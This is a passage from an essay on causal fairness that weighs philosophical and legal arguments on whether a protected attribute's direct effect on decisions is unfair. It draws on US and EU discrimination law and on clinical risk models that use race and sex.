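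In the employer's example, the correction moves each group's expected rating towards the other's by half the direct effect, so group 0 gains 1 point and group 1 loses 1. The corrected predictor is 1.5M + 1. The attribute-blind predictor 2M fails this criterion because its extra weight on the test score recovers part of the direct effect.

Recent papers also count the direct effect as unfair. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) labels the arrow from A to Y "Unfair" in a table of pathways, and *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) equates a natural direct effect of zero with "no direct discrimination". *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers AI agents, which avoid direct discrimination only if the effect is zero in every context and for every decision.

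Calling the effect "direct discrimination" does not show that it is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* notes that it is contested whether discrimination is wrong by definition or only by a further moral judgement. If the term only names an arrow in a causal graph, a criterion that prohibits the direct effect still needs an argument for why the effect is unfair.

### Treating like cases alike

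The most familiar argument has three premises:

1. A decision-maker should treat two people the same if they are the same in every respect relevant to the decision.
2. Membership of a protected group is not a relevant respect.
3. If the attribute has a direct effect on the decision, some people who differ only in that attribute receive different treatment.

The decision-maker should therefore remove the direct effect. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* finds that this idea underlies the "similarly situated persons" test in US law, which compares a person with someone very similar who lacks the protected attribute. It also notes that courts have struggled to define how similar the two must be. Computer scientists face the same difficulty with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. According to *Algorithmic fairness in computational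 medicine*, difficulty measuring similarity often limits the principle's practical use.

Most of the disagreement is about whether group membership is relevant. Suppose two applicants to the employer both score 3 on the test, but the one from group 0 has an expected rating of 4.5 and the one from group 1 has an expected rating of 6.5. If a trait is relevant whenever it helps predict performance, group membership is relevant here, and the principle of like treatment allows the employer to use it. Anyone who wants to forbid this must mean moral relevance, where a trait can improve a prediction and still be the wrong kind of reason to hire someone. Many people think this about race and sex. But the second premise then assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove, so it needs separate support.

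The argument also applies only to decisions and the predictions that determine them, not to outcomes such as loan repayment.

Another objection concerns who the complainant is compared with. *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes a ceteris paribus comparator, who differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute, from a mutatis mutandis comparator, whose other traits also differ as they would if the attribute had been different, and favours the second for testing future cases. For an applicant from group 1 with a score of 3, the ceteris paribus comparator is an applicant from group 0 with the same score. The mutatis mutandis comparator is an applicant from group 0 with a score of 1, because membership of group 1 adds 2 points. Under the second comparison, the direct effect would still be unfair, and the principle of like treatment would also cover the attribute's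 influence through the test score.

### An influence with no reason behind it

Another argument is based on the idea of resolving variables. An institution that treats two groups differently should have a reason, and that reason should be some further fact about the people, such as the department they applied to or their qualifications. A variable on a mediated path can supply that fact, but the direct path has no variable between the protected attribute and the decision, so the institution has no such reason for a direct effect.

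This argument does not account for reasons that concern the attribute itself. A clinic has a good reason to invite women and not men to cervical screening, but a graph with only sex and the invitation would show a direct effect. A defender of the ban can reply that the graph is incomplete. If the analyst adds a resolving variable for whether the patient has a cervix, the influence of sex runs through that variable and the direct effect disappears.

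The reply works for the clinic, but it makes the ban a weaker claim. If every good reason can become a mediator, the direct effect is whatever influence the analyst has not yet explained. Di Stefano and colleagues accept part of this when they point out that the direct effect includes effects through unobserved variables. In the employer's case, nobody has explained why members of group 1 get ratings 2 points higher at the same test score. Their supervisors may favour them, or they may have useful experience that the employer did not record. Under a ban on the direct path, the employer must leave those 2 points out until someone finds a reason for them. This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof, especially where prejudice is a likely explanation, but it does not show that the 2 points are unfair.

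### Traits outside a person's control

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, in *Discrimination and Social Meaning*, defines direct discrimination in morally neutral terms, as treating one person differently from another because of a trait. By this definition, a law firm discriminates directly when it hires only people who have passed the bar exam. Hellman observes that race may seem different because people cannot control their race but have a good deal of control over whether they pass the exam. On this view, the direct effect is unfair because it makes people better or worse off for something they did not do.

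People's lack of control over their race or sex explains some of the unease about these attributes, but it does not explain why the direct effect in particular would be unfair. In the employer's example, applicants from group 1 did nothing to earn either the 2 points that membership adds directly or the 3 that it adds through the test score. An objection to unchosen advantages therefore supports banning both effects, as counterfactual fairness does. It may also apply to individual differences in e, since some of these presumably come from talent or upbringing, which applicants did not choose either.

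One defense of the distinction is that mediated paths often contain a choice. Women who applied to Berkeley chose which departments to apply to, but they did not choose to be women. This defense fits the department path reasonably well, though Bickel and colleagues thought upbringing and schooling had shaped those choices. It does not fit the test score, which rises by 2 points for members of group 1 whatever they choose.

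The premise also does not cover some protected traits. Hellman's examples of traits covered by anti-discrimination law include religion, which people can change. Many would still object to an employer who rejected a convert for converting. Few people object when an airline turns away an applicant because of poor eyesight, even though the applicant did not choose to have it.

### Disrespect

Other philosophers locate the wrong in the decision-maker's attitude. Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is intrinsically wrong because it shows disrespect for the personhood of those it disfavours. This better explains why the direct path matters. A committee that rejects a woman because it thinks women less worth educating acts on a low opinion of her as a person, whereas one that rejects her because her chosen department has few places need not hold any opinion of women.

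However, the causal graph does not show the attitude behind a decision. An equation that gives men a higher chance of admission could describe a contemptuous committee or one that relied on a statistical forecast. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, report that computer scientists use "discrimination" for unfairness that comes from human prejudice and stereotyping, whether intentional or not. The size of a direct effect cannot show whether prejudice produced it. Disrespect also does not always produce a direct effect. An employer who wants to keep out one group could pick a test on which its members do badly and apply the same pass mark to everyone.

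One objection to using the attribute, whatever the motive, is that it disrespects individuals by judging them by their group's average. This objection needs a further premise about why some groups are different, such as a history of exclusion or the message the practice sends, because the employer's permitted predictor, 1.5M, also relies on an average, that of people with the same test score. With that premise, the objection supports a firm ban where using race or sex would demean people and a weaker ban elsewhere.

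Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, build on Kusner and colleagues to argue that an act is discriminatory only if it meets a counterfactual condition. They criticise Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination for including cases that are not discriminatory, and Hellman's account for lacking explanatory power because it omits such a condition. Their proposal helps to explain why causal methods are suited to studying discrimination. But an act that meets the condition may still not be discriminatory, so the proposal alone cannot establish that every direct effect is unfair.

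These accounts also allow that mediated effects can be harmful. In *Moreau on Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) praises the philosopher Sophia Moreau for showing how both direct and indirect discrimination can be wrong. If Moreau is right, Di Stefano and colleagues' criterion is at best incomplete, because it relies on screening inputs to catch every wrong that occurs through a mediator.

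### A rule that is easy to state and check

The last argument is that a ban on direct effects is easy to follow and check. Staff can follow the rule "do not use race" without a theory of justice, and a regulator can test a model by changing only the race input and seeing whether the output changes. Deciding which mediated paths are fair requires a judgement on each variable. Even if some direct effects are harmless, a clear rule that occasionally forbids too much may work better than a flexible one that institutions can interpret in their own favour.

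The simple version of the rule is easy to check but accomplishes little. Zhang and colleagues note that dropping the attribute from a model removes direct discrimination but leaves indirect discrimination in place, often with a significant loss of accuracy. For the employer, dropping A reduces the gap between the groups only from 5 to 4. Di Stefano and colleagues' stricter rule reduces it to 3, but a regulator could not enforce that rule just by inspecting the model's inputs, because it requires an estimate of how A directly affects the ratings themselves, and so a causal model that others can dispute.

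Some systems also have no separate input for sex or race that a regulator could change. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tests AI models that score résumés, some of which are images that include the applicant's photograph. A model can react to the sex or race it detects in the photograph even if neither is recorded anywhere else. In the text versions, the applicant's name provides similar information. *PopResume* treats the name as a mediator and calls its influence redlining, but one might equally say that an employer who rejects someone on seeing a typically female name is acting on sex.

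This kind of check also needs data on the protected attribute, which organisations may have avoided collecting. Yu and colleagues found that real résumé datasets usually omit applicants' demographic details for privacy reasons, so they built 60,800 artificial résumés from US population statistics. A university that never records applicants' sex can be sure that its model does not take sex as an input. But if admissions staff meet applicants in person, the university has no records for checking whether staff treat men and women differently.

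## Does discrimination law forbid every direct effect?

Another argument for the ban is that the law already contains it. Plečko and Bareinboim relied on this when they concluded that the salary model violated the US doctrine of disparate treatment. US law separates disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification. EU law has a similar division between direct and indirect discrimination. Many researchers match the direct path to disparate treatment and the mediated paths to disparate impact, but the legal categories divide the paths differently:

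| What the decision rule uses | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| The protected attribute itself | Disparate treatment, with narrow exceptions | Direct discrimination, with listed exceptions |
| A trait inseparable from the attribute, such as pregnancy | Disparate treatment, for pregnancy by statute | Direct discrimination |
| A mediator chosen in order to exclude a group | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
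| A mediator chosen for ordinary reasons | Disparate impact, with a business necessity defence | Indirect discrimination, with a justification defence |
| A variable that shares a cause with the attribute | Disparate impact, with the same defence | Indirect discrimination, with the same defence |

Only the first row has a direct path from the attribute to the decision, and in the last row the attribute has no effect on the decision. In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, believers could still bring a disparate impact claim against the company that hires on education alone, because they would have to show that the hiring practice caused the disparity, but not that religion caused it.

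### The "but for" test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against anyone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that a trait meets this condition if the outcome would have been different but for the trait. A court imagines changing one thing at a time and checks whether the outcome changes, which is close to computing a direct effect for a single person.

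Whether sex has a direct effect depends on what the court holds fixed. In *Bostock*, employers had fired workers for being gay or transgender. The Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, switching sex changes the outcome. The employers preferred to compare a gay man with a lesbian. They would have fired both, so switching sex changes nothing in that comparison. A graph with "attracted to men" as the mediator has a direct path from sex to dismissal, while a graph with "attracted to the same sex" has none. The majority chose the first comparison because an employer can't identify a worker as gay without referring to the worker's sex.

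If the court holds nothing fixed, the but-for test covers far more. In the employer's example, any applicant from group 0 could truthfully claim that the predictor 1.5M would have given them a higher prediction but for their group membership, because their test score would have been higher. A US court would still normally treat the employer's test as a neutral practice and ask whether it has a disparate impact.

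The test also protects individuals, so an average effect of zero is not a defence. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire mothers of pre-school children but hired fathers of children the same age. At least 75 percent of the people it hired for the job were women, but the Supreme Court still found that the policy treated the sexes differently. A model that satisfies a constraint on the average effect by raising predictions for some women and lowering them for others would have the same problem.

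Congress widened the prohibition further in 1991. An employer now violates Title VII if a protected trait was a motivating factor in a decision, even if the trait had no effect on the outcome because other factors would have led to the same result. The claimant can't get damages or the job in that case.

### Accurate predictions in pensions and insurance

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay 14.84 percent more into their pension fund than male employees on the same salary. Women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that this was true but held the policy unlawful. Many women do not live as long as the average man, and they had still paid more because of their sex.

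*Manhart* shows that a real direct effect on an outcome does not justify a direct effect on a decision. Sex helped predict how long employees would live, and the department set contributions accordingly. Under the algorithmic business necessity test, an analyst could place the direct path in the necessity set, and the policy would pass. Title VII does not allow this, because it expressly rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

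The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). Directive 2004/113, which covers sex discrimination in goods and services, required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states allow differences based on accurate actuarial data, with no end date. The Court held that an exception without a time limit defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment, and struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, point out that the Court ruled this way even though sex is useful for predicting claims.

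Both rulings concern what an institution charges people. Neither prevents an actuary from estimating how sex affects lifespan or accidents. Similarly, the law restricts the use of 2A + 1.5M to choose between applicants in the running example, but it doesn't stop the employer from finding that members of group 1 get ratings 2 points higher.

### Direct effects that the law permits

Title VII lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin, but never race, where the trait is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Courts read this exception narrowly. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed Alabama to hire only men for some guard jobs in its violent maximum-security prisons. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), it refused to let a battery maker keep fertile women out of jobs with lead exposure, because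 those women could make batteries as well as anyone else.

The Supreme Court has also permitted some voluntary affirmative action. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld a California county's decision to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. The county had counted her sex in her favour under a plan to correct a severe imbalance between men and women in the job. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows a statistically sound scoring system to use an applicant's age, as long as it does not count old age against the applicant.

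Government bodies may classify people by race only if this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard known as strict scrutiny. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) held that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed this standard. Harvard is private, but it accepts federal money, so Title VI of the Civil Rights Act holds it to the same standard. The Court noted that earlier cases had accepted two interests as compelling, remedying specific past violations of the law and preventing serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot. It still allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, if they tie this to the applicant's own character or abilities. For example, a university may credit an applicant for courage in the face of discrimination. In a causal graph,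 race then affects admission through the applicant's experience, while a direct effect of race on admission remains forbidden. The Court warned universities not to use essays to bring back the old programs.

EU directives work differently. A rule that disadvantages a group indirectly is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The definition of direct discrimination contains no such test, so an employer can't defend it by showing that it had a good purpose and acted proportionately. Only the exceptions written into the directives apply:

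- An employer may require a protected trait where it is a genuine and determining requirement of the job. Unlike the US exception, this one extends to race.
- Member states may allow different treatment by age if it has an objective justification, such as an employment policy aim.
- A provider may offer a service to one sex only if it has a legitimate aim and the restriction is proportionate.
- Member states may permit positive action to compensate for existing disadvantages.

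The Court of Justice limits positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider reasons specific to each male candidate.

### Proxies that count as direct discrimination

An attribute-blind model has no direct path from A to its prediction, but under EU law it can still discriminate directly. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer turned down a woman because she was pregnant. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, although pregnancy is a mediator on any ordinary causal graph.

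Weerts and colleagues build a test for algorithms from such cases. A claimant would have to show proxy capacity, meaning that an input is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic, and proxy use, meaning that this input led the model to treat the claimant less favourably. If the claimant shows both, the company usually cannot offer a justification. A weaker proxy makes the case indirect discrimination, which the company can try to justify.

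UK courts use a strict version of the link. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council gave free swimming pool entry to people who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule did not mention sex, but it disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, and the House of Lords found direct discrimination. From this and similar cases, Weerts and colleagues infer that the link must be deterministic, meaning that the rule would not have disadvantaged the claimant but for the protected trait. They acknowledge that no court has stated this requirement, and one of their examples fits it poorly. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice found that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct religious discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

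They apply the test to Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that is often used to predict income. Its "relationship" variable records a person's position in the household. The variable's mutual information with sex is only 0.271, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means the two are interchangeable. But the category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, so a model that gave husbands a better score would be relying on sex even if the sex column were deleted. An average measure of association can miss this because it also counts categories that both sexes share.

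A combination of inputs may be a proxy when no single input is. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attendance at the school nor age alone identifies someone as a man, but attendance together with a high enough age does. Courts have not settled how complicated such a combination can be and still count as a proxy.

Under this argument, EU law is stricter than a ban on the direct path, but it does not treat every mediated effect as direct discrimination. In the employer's example, the two groups' test scores vary widely and overlap, so using the test score would fall under the rules on indirect discrimination.

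### A neutral rule adopted for a discriminatory reason

US law forbids some mediated effects because of the decision-maker's purpose. In 1957 Alabama redrew the city limits of Tuskegee from a square into a 28-sided figure. The change removed almost all of the city's roughly 400 Black voters and none of its white voters. The new rule depended only on where people lived, so race had no direct effect on who could vote in city elections. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would violate the Constitution.

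A causal graph of the voting rule contains race, address and eligibility, but not the legislature's reason for choosing those boundaries. Similarly, an employer who picked a test to keep group 0 out might end up with the same predictor, 1.5M, as one who chose it in good faith.

*CHEZ* (2015) shows that direct discrimination need not depend on the claimant's own attribute either. A Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters at a height of six to seven metres in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The claimant ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. Changing only her ethnicity in a causal model would not change the height of her meter. The Court of Justice held that she could still claim direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had.

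### An estimated direct effect without a violation

An analyst can also find a direct effect where a court finds no unlawful treatment. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for 39 non-racial factors, the study found that defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black victims. The protected attribute was the victim's race. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld the sentence by five votes to four, because the statistics did not prove that anyone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in McCleskey's own case.

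Courts give statistics more weight in employment cases, where they can help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. Even there, an estimate of the direct effect is evidence and not itself a violation. An employer can answer that the analyst left out a legitimate factor, such as experience.

A "but for" cause need not be the legal reason for a decision. Weerts and colleagues describe *B v A*, a UK case in which a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship broke down. She argued that if she were a man, there would have been no relationship and she would have kept her job. The tribunal rejected her claim because the reason for her dismissal was the breakdown of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background. A causal graph that included sex and dismissal but omitted the relationship would show a direct effect of sex on dismissal.

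### Using the attribute to correct a model

Removing an unfair effect usually requires data on the attribute, so the correction may itself be disparate treatment. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that it often is not. Other legal scholars, including Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, had defended such corrections under the rules on affirmative action. Kim objects that they concede too much by assuming that the correction discriminates against white people, because it must then meet a demanding standard of justification.

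Kim argues that no single correct model exists before the developer considers race. Developers choose the training data, the target and the method, and several models may be equally accurate overall while ranking individuals differently. An applicant who would have done better under a discarded version has therefore not necessarily lost anything they were entitled to. Replacing unrepresentative data or redefining a badly chosen target removes an obstacle without preferring anyone by race. Kim finds the case harder when a model takes race as an input to its predictions, and accepts that some corrections are probably illegal.

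The employer's predictors show why this distinction matters. For 1.5M, the employer uses A to estimate the weight on the test score, but then applies the same formula to everyone. With the counterfactually fair predictor, 1.5M − 3A, it adjusts each applicant's score by group. If A is race or sex, that adjustment very probably violates another provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests on the basis of a protected trait. Chiappa and Gillam's corrected predictor, 1.5M − A, has the same problem, so two methods for removing the influence of race or sex would very probably be unlawful in US hiring.

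The US Justice Department takes a stricter view than Kim. Its Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), says that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, 1.5M could be unlawful if the employer chose it over 2M to narrow the gap between the groups. The employer would be in a better legal position if its purpose had been to remove the extra weight the test score carried as a stand-in for group membership. With a machine learning model, the constraint in the training code could become evidence of the developer's purpose.

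Supreme Court authority is mixed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Court held that this was disparate treatment. But the majority added that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races before giving it. The Office of Legal Counsel relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about electoral districts, and partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to review a Virginia high school's admissions policy. An appeals court had upheld that policy, so the dissent is weak support for a general rule. Kim's position is the better reading of *Ricci* for changes made during design, but a developer who aims for a particular racial balance now runs a serious legal risk.

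### Disparate impact enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules that apply to mediated paths. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order required every agency to give enforcement of disparate impact rules low priority and the Attorney General to begin repealing the relevant Title VI regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) changed its own regulations on 10 December to prohibit only intentional discrimination by organisations that receive its funds.

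Other agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights regulations in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation, effective 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces that test to 1977, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the change. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, saying that they exceed its authority and push companies to decide by race (Law360,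 *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). For housing, HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts.

The Office of Legal Counsel makes the most detailed legal argument in its opinion of 9 June, written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It argues that liability for unequal results alone pressures employers to use race, and that disparate impact should serve only to expose probable intentional discrimination. The office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and would require a claimant to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well.

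On this reading, a claimant could hardly challenge the employer's use of the blind predictor 2M. The test score is presumptively job-related, and the alternative 1.5M is not equally effective because it is less accurate. Title VII would then cover little more than the direct path and mediators chosen for a suspicious reason. The reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court created disparate impact liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power was still serious, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

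The EEOC has taken similar steps. On 30 June it withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders considered the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring procedures, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

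None of these steps repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the June opinion binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves state-law claims in place. Some states have extended their discrimination laws to automated decisions. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The zip code ban forbids a specific mediated path, the one that runs from protected class through zip code. The executive order told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules.

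### Sensitive data in the EU

EU data protection law affects whether an institution can check for these effects. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on race or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so an employer can check for a direct effect of sex under the ordinary data protection rules.

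Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds an exception. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, university admissions and credit scoring, may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from third parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

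The exception allows a provider to analyse the data, but it does not change the definition of direct discrimination. A provider could use applicants' ethnic origin to find that a hiring model should weight the test score at 1.5 instead of 2. If the finished model added or subtracted points based on each applicant's ethnic origin, the employer using it would still need to rely on an exception in the equality directives.

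## When is a direct effect said to be legitimate?

Few authors on causal fairness defend a direct effect. Nabi and Benkeser, for example, assume throughout their main text that the direct path is unfair and leave the alternative to an appendix. The defences come mostly from medicine, insurance and criminal justice, where practitioners argue that predictions that ignore sex or race contain avoidable errors. (Affirmative action has a different rationale, which is to remedy exclusion.)

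A direct effect on a prediction is accurate if it equals the attribute's direct effect on the outcome the model predicts, but that does not make it fair. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes a case from intensive care, where minority patients survived more often than other patients who were alike on every other variable. The suggested explanation is that people with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with less severe conditions, some of them preventable. A survival score that included this effect would be more accurate. But if a hospital used the score to give scarce beds to the patients in most danger, minority patients would lose priority because they had received worse care earlier.

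### Estimating a patient's own risk

Accuracy matters most directly when the decision is meant to benefit the person it concerns. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, Manski (2021) argues that for a doctor trying to do the best for a patient, race is one more observable fact that may improve a prediction. Manski rejects the proposal that doctors should use race only when a plausible causal mechanism explains why risk differs by race, because a pattern can be a reliable guide even if nobody knows its cause.

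Diabetes screening is a good test of this argument. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used national survey data on about 18,000 US adults to compare a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index (BMI) with one that also uses race and ethnicity. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5 percent. Among Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1 percent under the race-blind model, about 2 percent had diabetes, so relying on that model would wrongly exclude them from screening. The model also underestimated the risk for Black and Hispanic patients. Among White Americans with a predicted risk of 2 percent, just under 1.5 percent had diabetes. Adding ten more variables, including waist size, family history and income, did not remove these errors.

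The errors cost little on average. Coots and colleagues value detecting a case at 70 times the cost of a screening test. If a test costs $100, an Asian American with a 2 percent risk who isn't screened loses an expected 0.02 × $7,000 − $100 = $40. But most people are far enough from the threshold to get the same advice from both models. The advice changes for 16 percent of Asian, 7 percent of White, 4 percent of Hispanic and 3 percent of Black adults. Using race is worth about $1.50 per person. Asian Americans gain nearly $8 each, and Black and Hispanic Americans gain a few cents.

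Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern for three other diseases. They took standard risk models that include race and averaged race out of the predictions. In the table, one unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or would develop it, before subtracting the cost.

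| Disease | Decision | Same decision without race | Benefit of the race-blind model per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Statins | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT screening | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

These figures are valid only if the models that include race are accurate. They show how much the additional accuracy would be worth, but not whether the models have it.

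Using race matters more when treatment is scarce. Doctors normally set the threshold where a treatment is barely worth having, so a patient the model puts on the wrong side loses little. Coots and colleagues imagine a shortage in which only the quarter of adults at highest risk, above 12 percent, can get statins. Misclassified patients then miss a treatment that would clearly help them. For Black patients, using race would add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 people to the 533 that the race-blind model provides. But patients are then competing for treatment, so moving one up the list moves another down. Accuracy is no longer in every patient's interest, and the case for using race becomes more like the case in hiring.

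The argument from accuracy supports a direct effect on the prediction that matches the direct effect on the outcome, and the two should match at each combination of the other variables. A model whose race effect is right on average but wrong for 40-year-olds with a low BMI does not help a patient in that group. The argument does not support leaving the direct effect unconstrained. In the employer's example, the unconstrained effect grew from 2 to 5 when the indirect path was unfair.

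### Guidance that drops race and keeps sex

US medical bodies have increasingly rejected the argument for race while accepting it for sex. Since 2013, doctors had estimated heart disease risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which differ for Black patients and everyone else. In March 2026, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology replaced them with the PREVENT equations, as Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. PREVENT leaves out race and can account for kidney function, long-term blood sugar and social deprivation, according to EBSCO. It still has separate equations for women and men.

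The same guideline also uses sex in its advice on scans for calcium in the heart's arteries, which can improve risk assessment from age 40 in men and 45 in women (Guideline Central, 2026). Doctors interpret a patient's result partly by comparing it with results from other people of the same age, sex and race, so the guideline still makes some use of race.

Practice also varies in other areas. The physician LaShyra Nolen, in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), notes that US high blood pressure guidelines dropped separate treatment advice for Black patients in 2025, but heart failure guidelines still contain race-based advice. US diabetes guidance still counts some racial and ethnic backgrounds as risk factors and uses a BMI threshold of 23 instead of 25 for people of Asian ancestry.

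Accuracy alone cannot justify treating race and sex differently, since either may improve a prediction. Defenders of the distinction say that sex affects disease through hormones and organs, while race is a social classification linked to disease largely through living conditions and access to care. This is a difference of degree, because sex is also a stand-in for things a doctor could measure, and it can be a poor one, as with a transgender patient who takes hormones.

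Another objection is that race-based scores judge individuals by the average of their group. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, describe this concern and the fear that race will be seen as a biological variable. They also report the opposite worry, that leaving race out makes predictions less accurate and may harm minority patients most. As in hiring, anyone who makes the objection must explain why racial averages are worse to use than other group averages, for example because of the history of racial medicine or the variety of people within each racial category.

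### Race as a stand-in in kidney and lung tests

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, recounts that US researchers found more creatinine on average in Black patients than in other patients with the same measured kidney function. From 1999, the standard equations therefore gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level. The adjustment came from real data, but the usual explanation, greater muscle mass, was unverified. Nolen argues that the adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed specialist care and transplants.

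A new equation for estimating kidney function in 2021 dropped race and kept age and sex. Mensah reviews its effect in HELIUS, a study of 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam. The new equation lowered estimates by 9 to 10 points in participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin. The share with estimates below 60, the level that indicates kidney disease, rose from 1.4 to 2.9 percent among Ghanaian participants and from 1.3 to 2.3 percent among African Surinamese participants. Among everyone else it fell from 1.2 to 0.8 percent. Overall diagnoses of chronic kidney disease barely changed, because most depended on protein in the urine, which the equation does not affect.

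HELIUS can't show which equation is more accurate, because the researchers did not follow participants to see whose kidneys failed. The participants were also young (mean age 44), so few were near the cutoff. Mensah warns that a shift of 9 or 10 points matters little at a level of 85 but can be decisive near 60.

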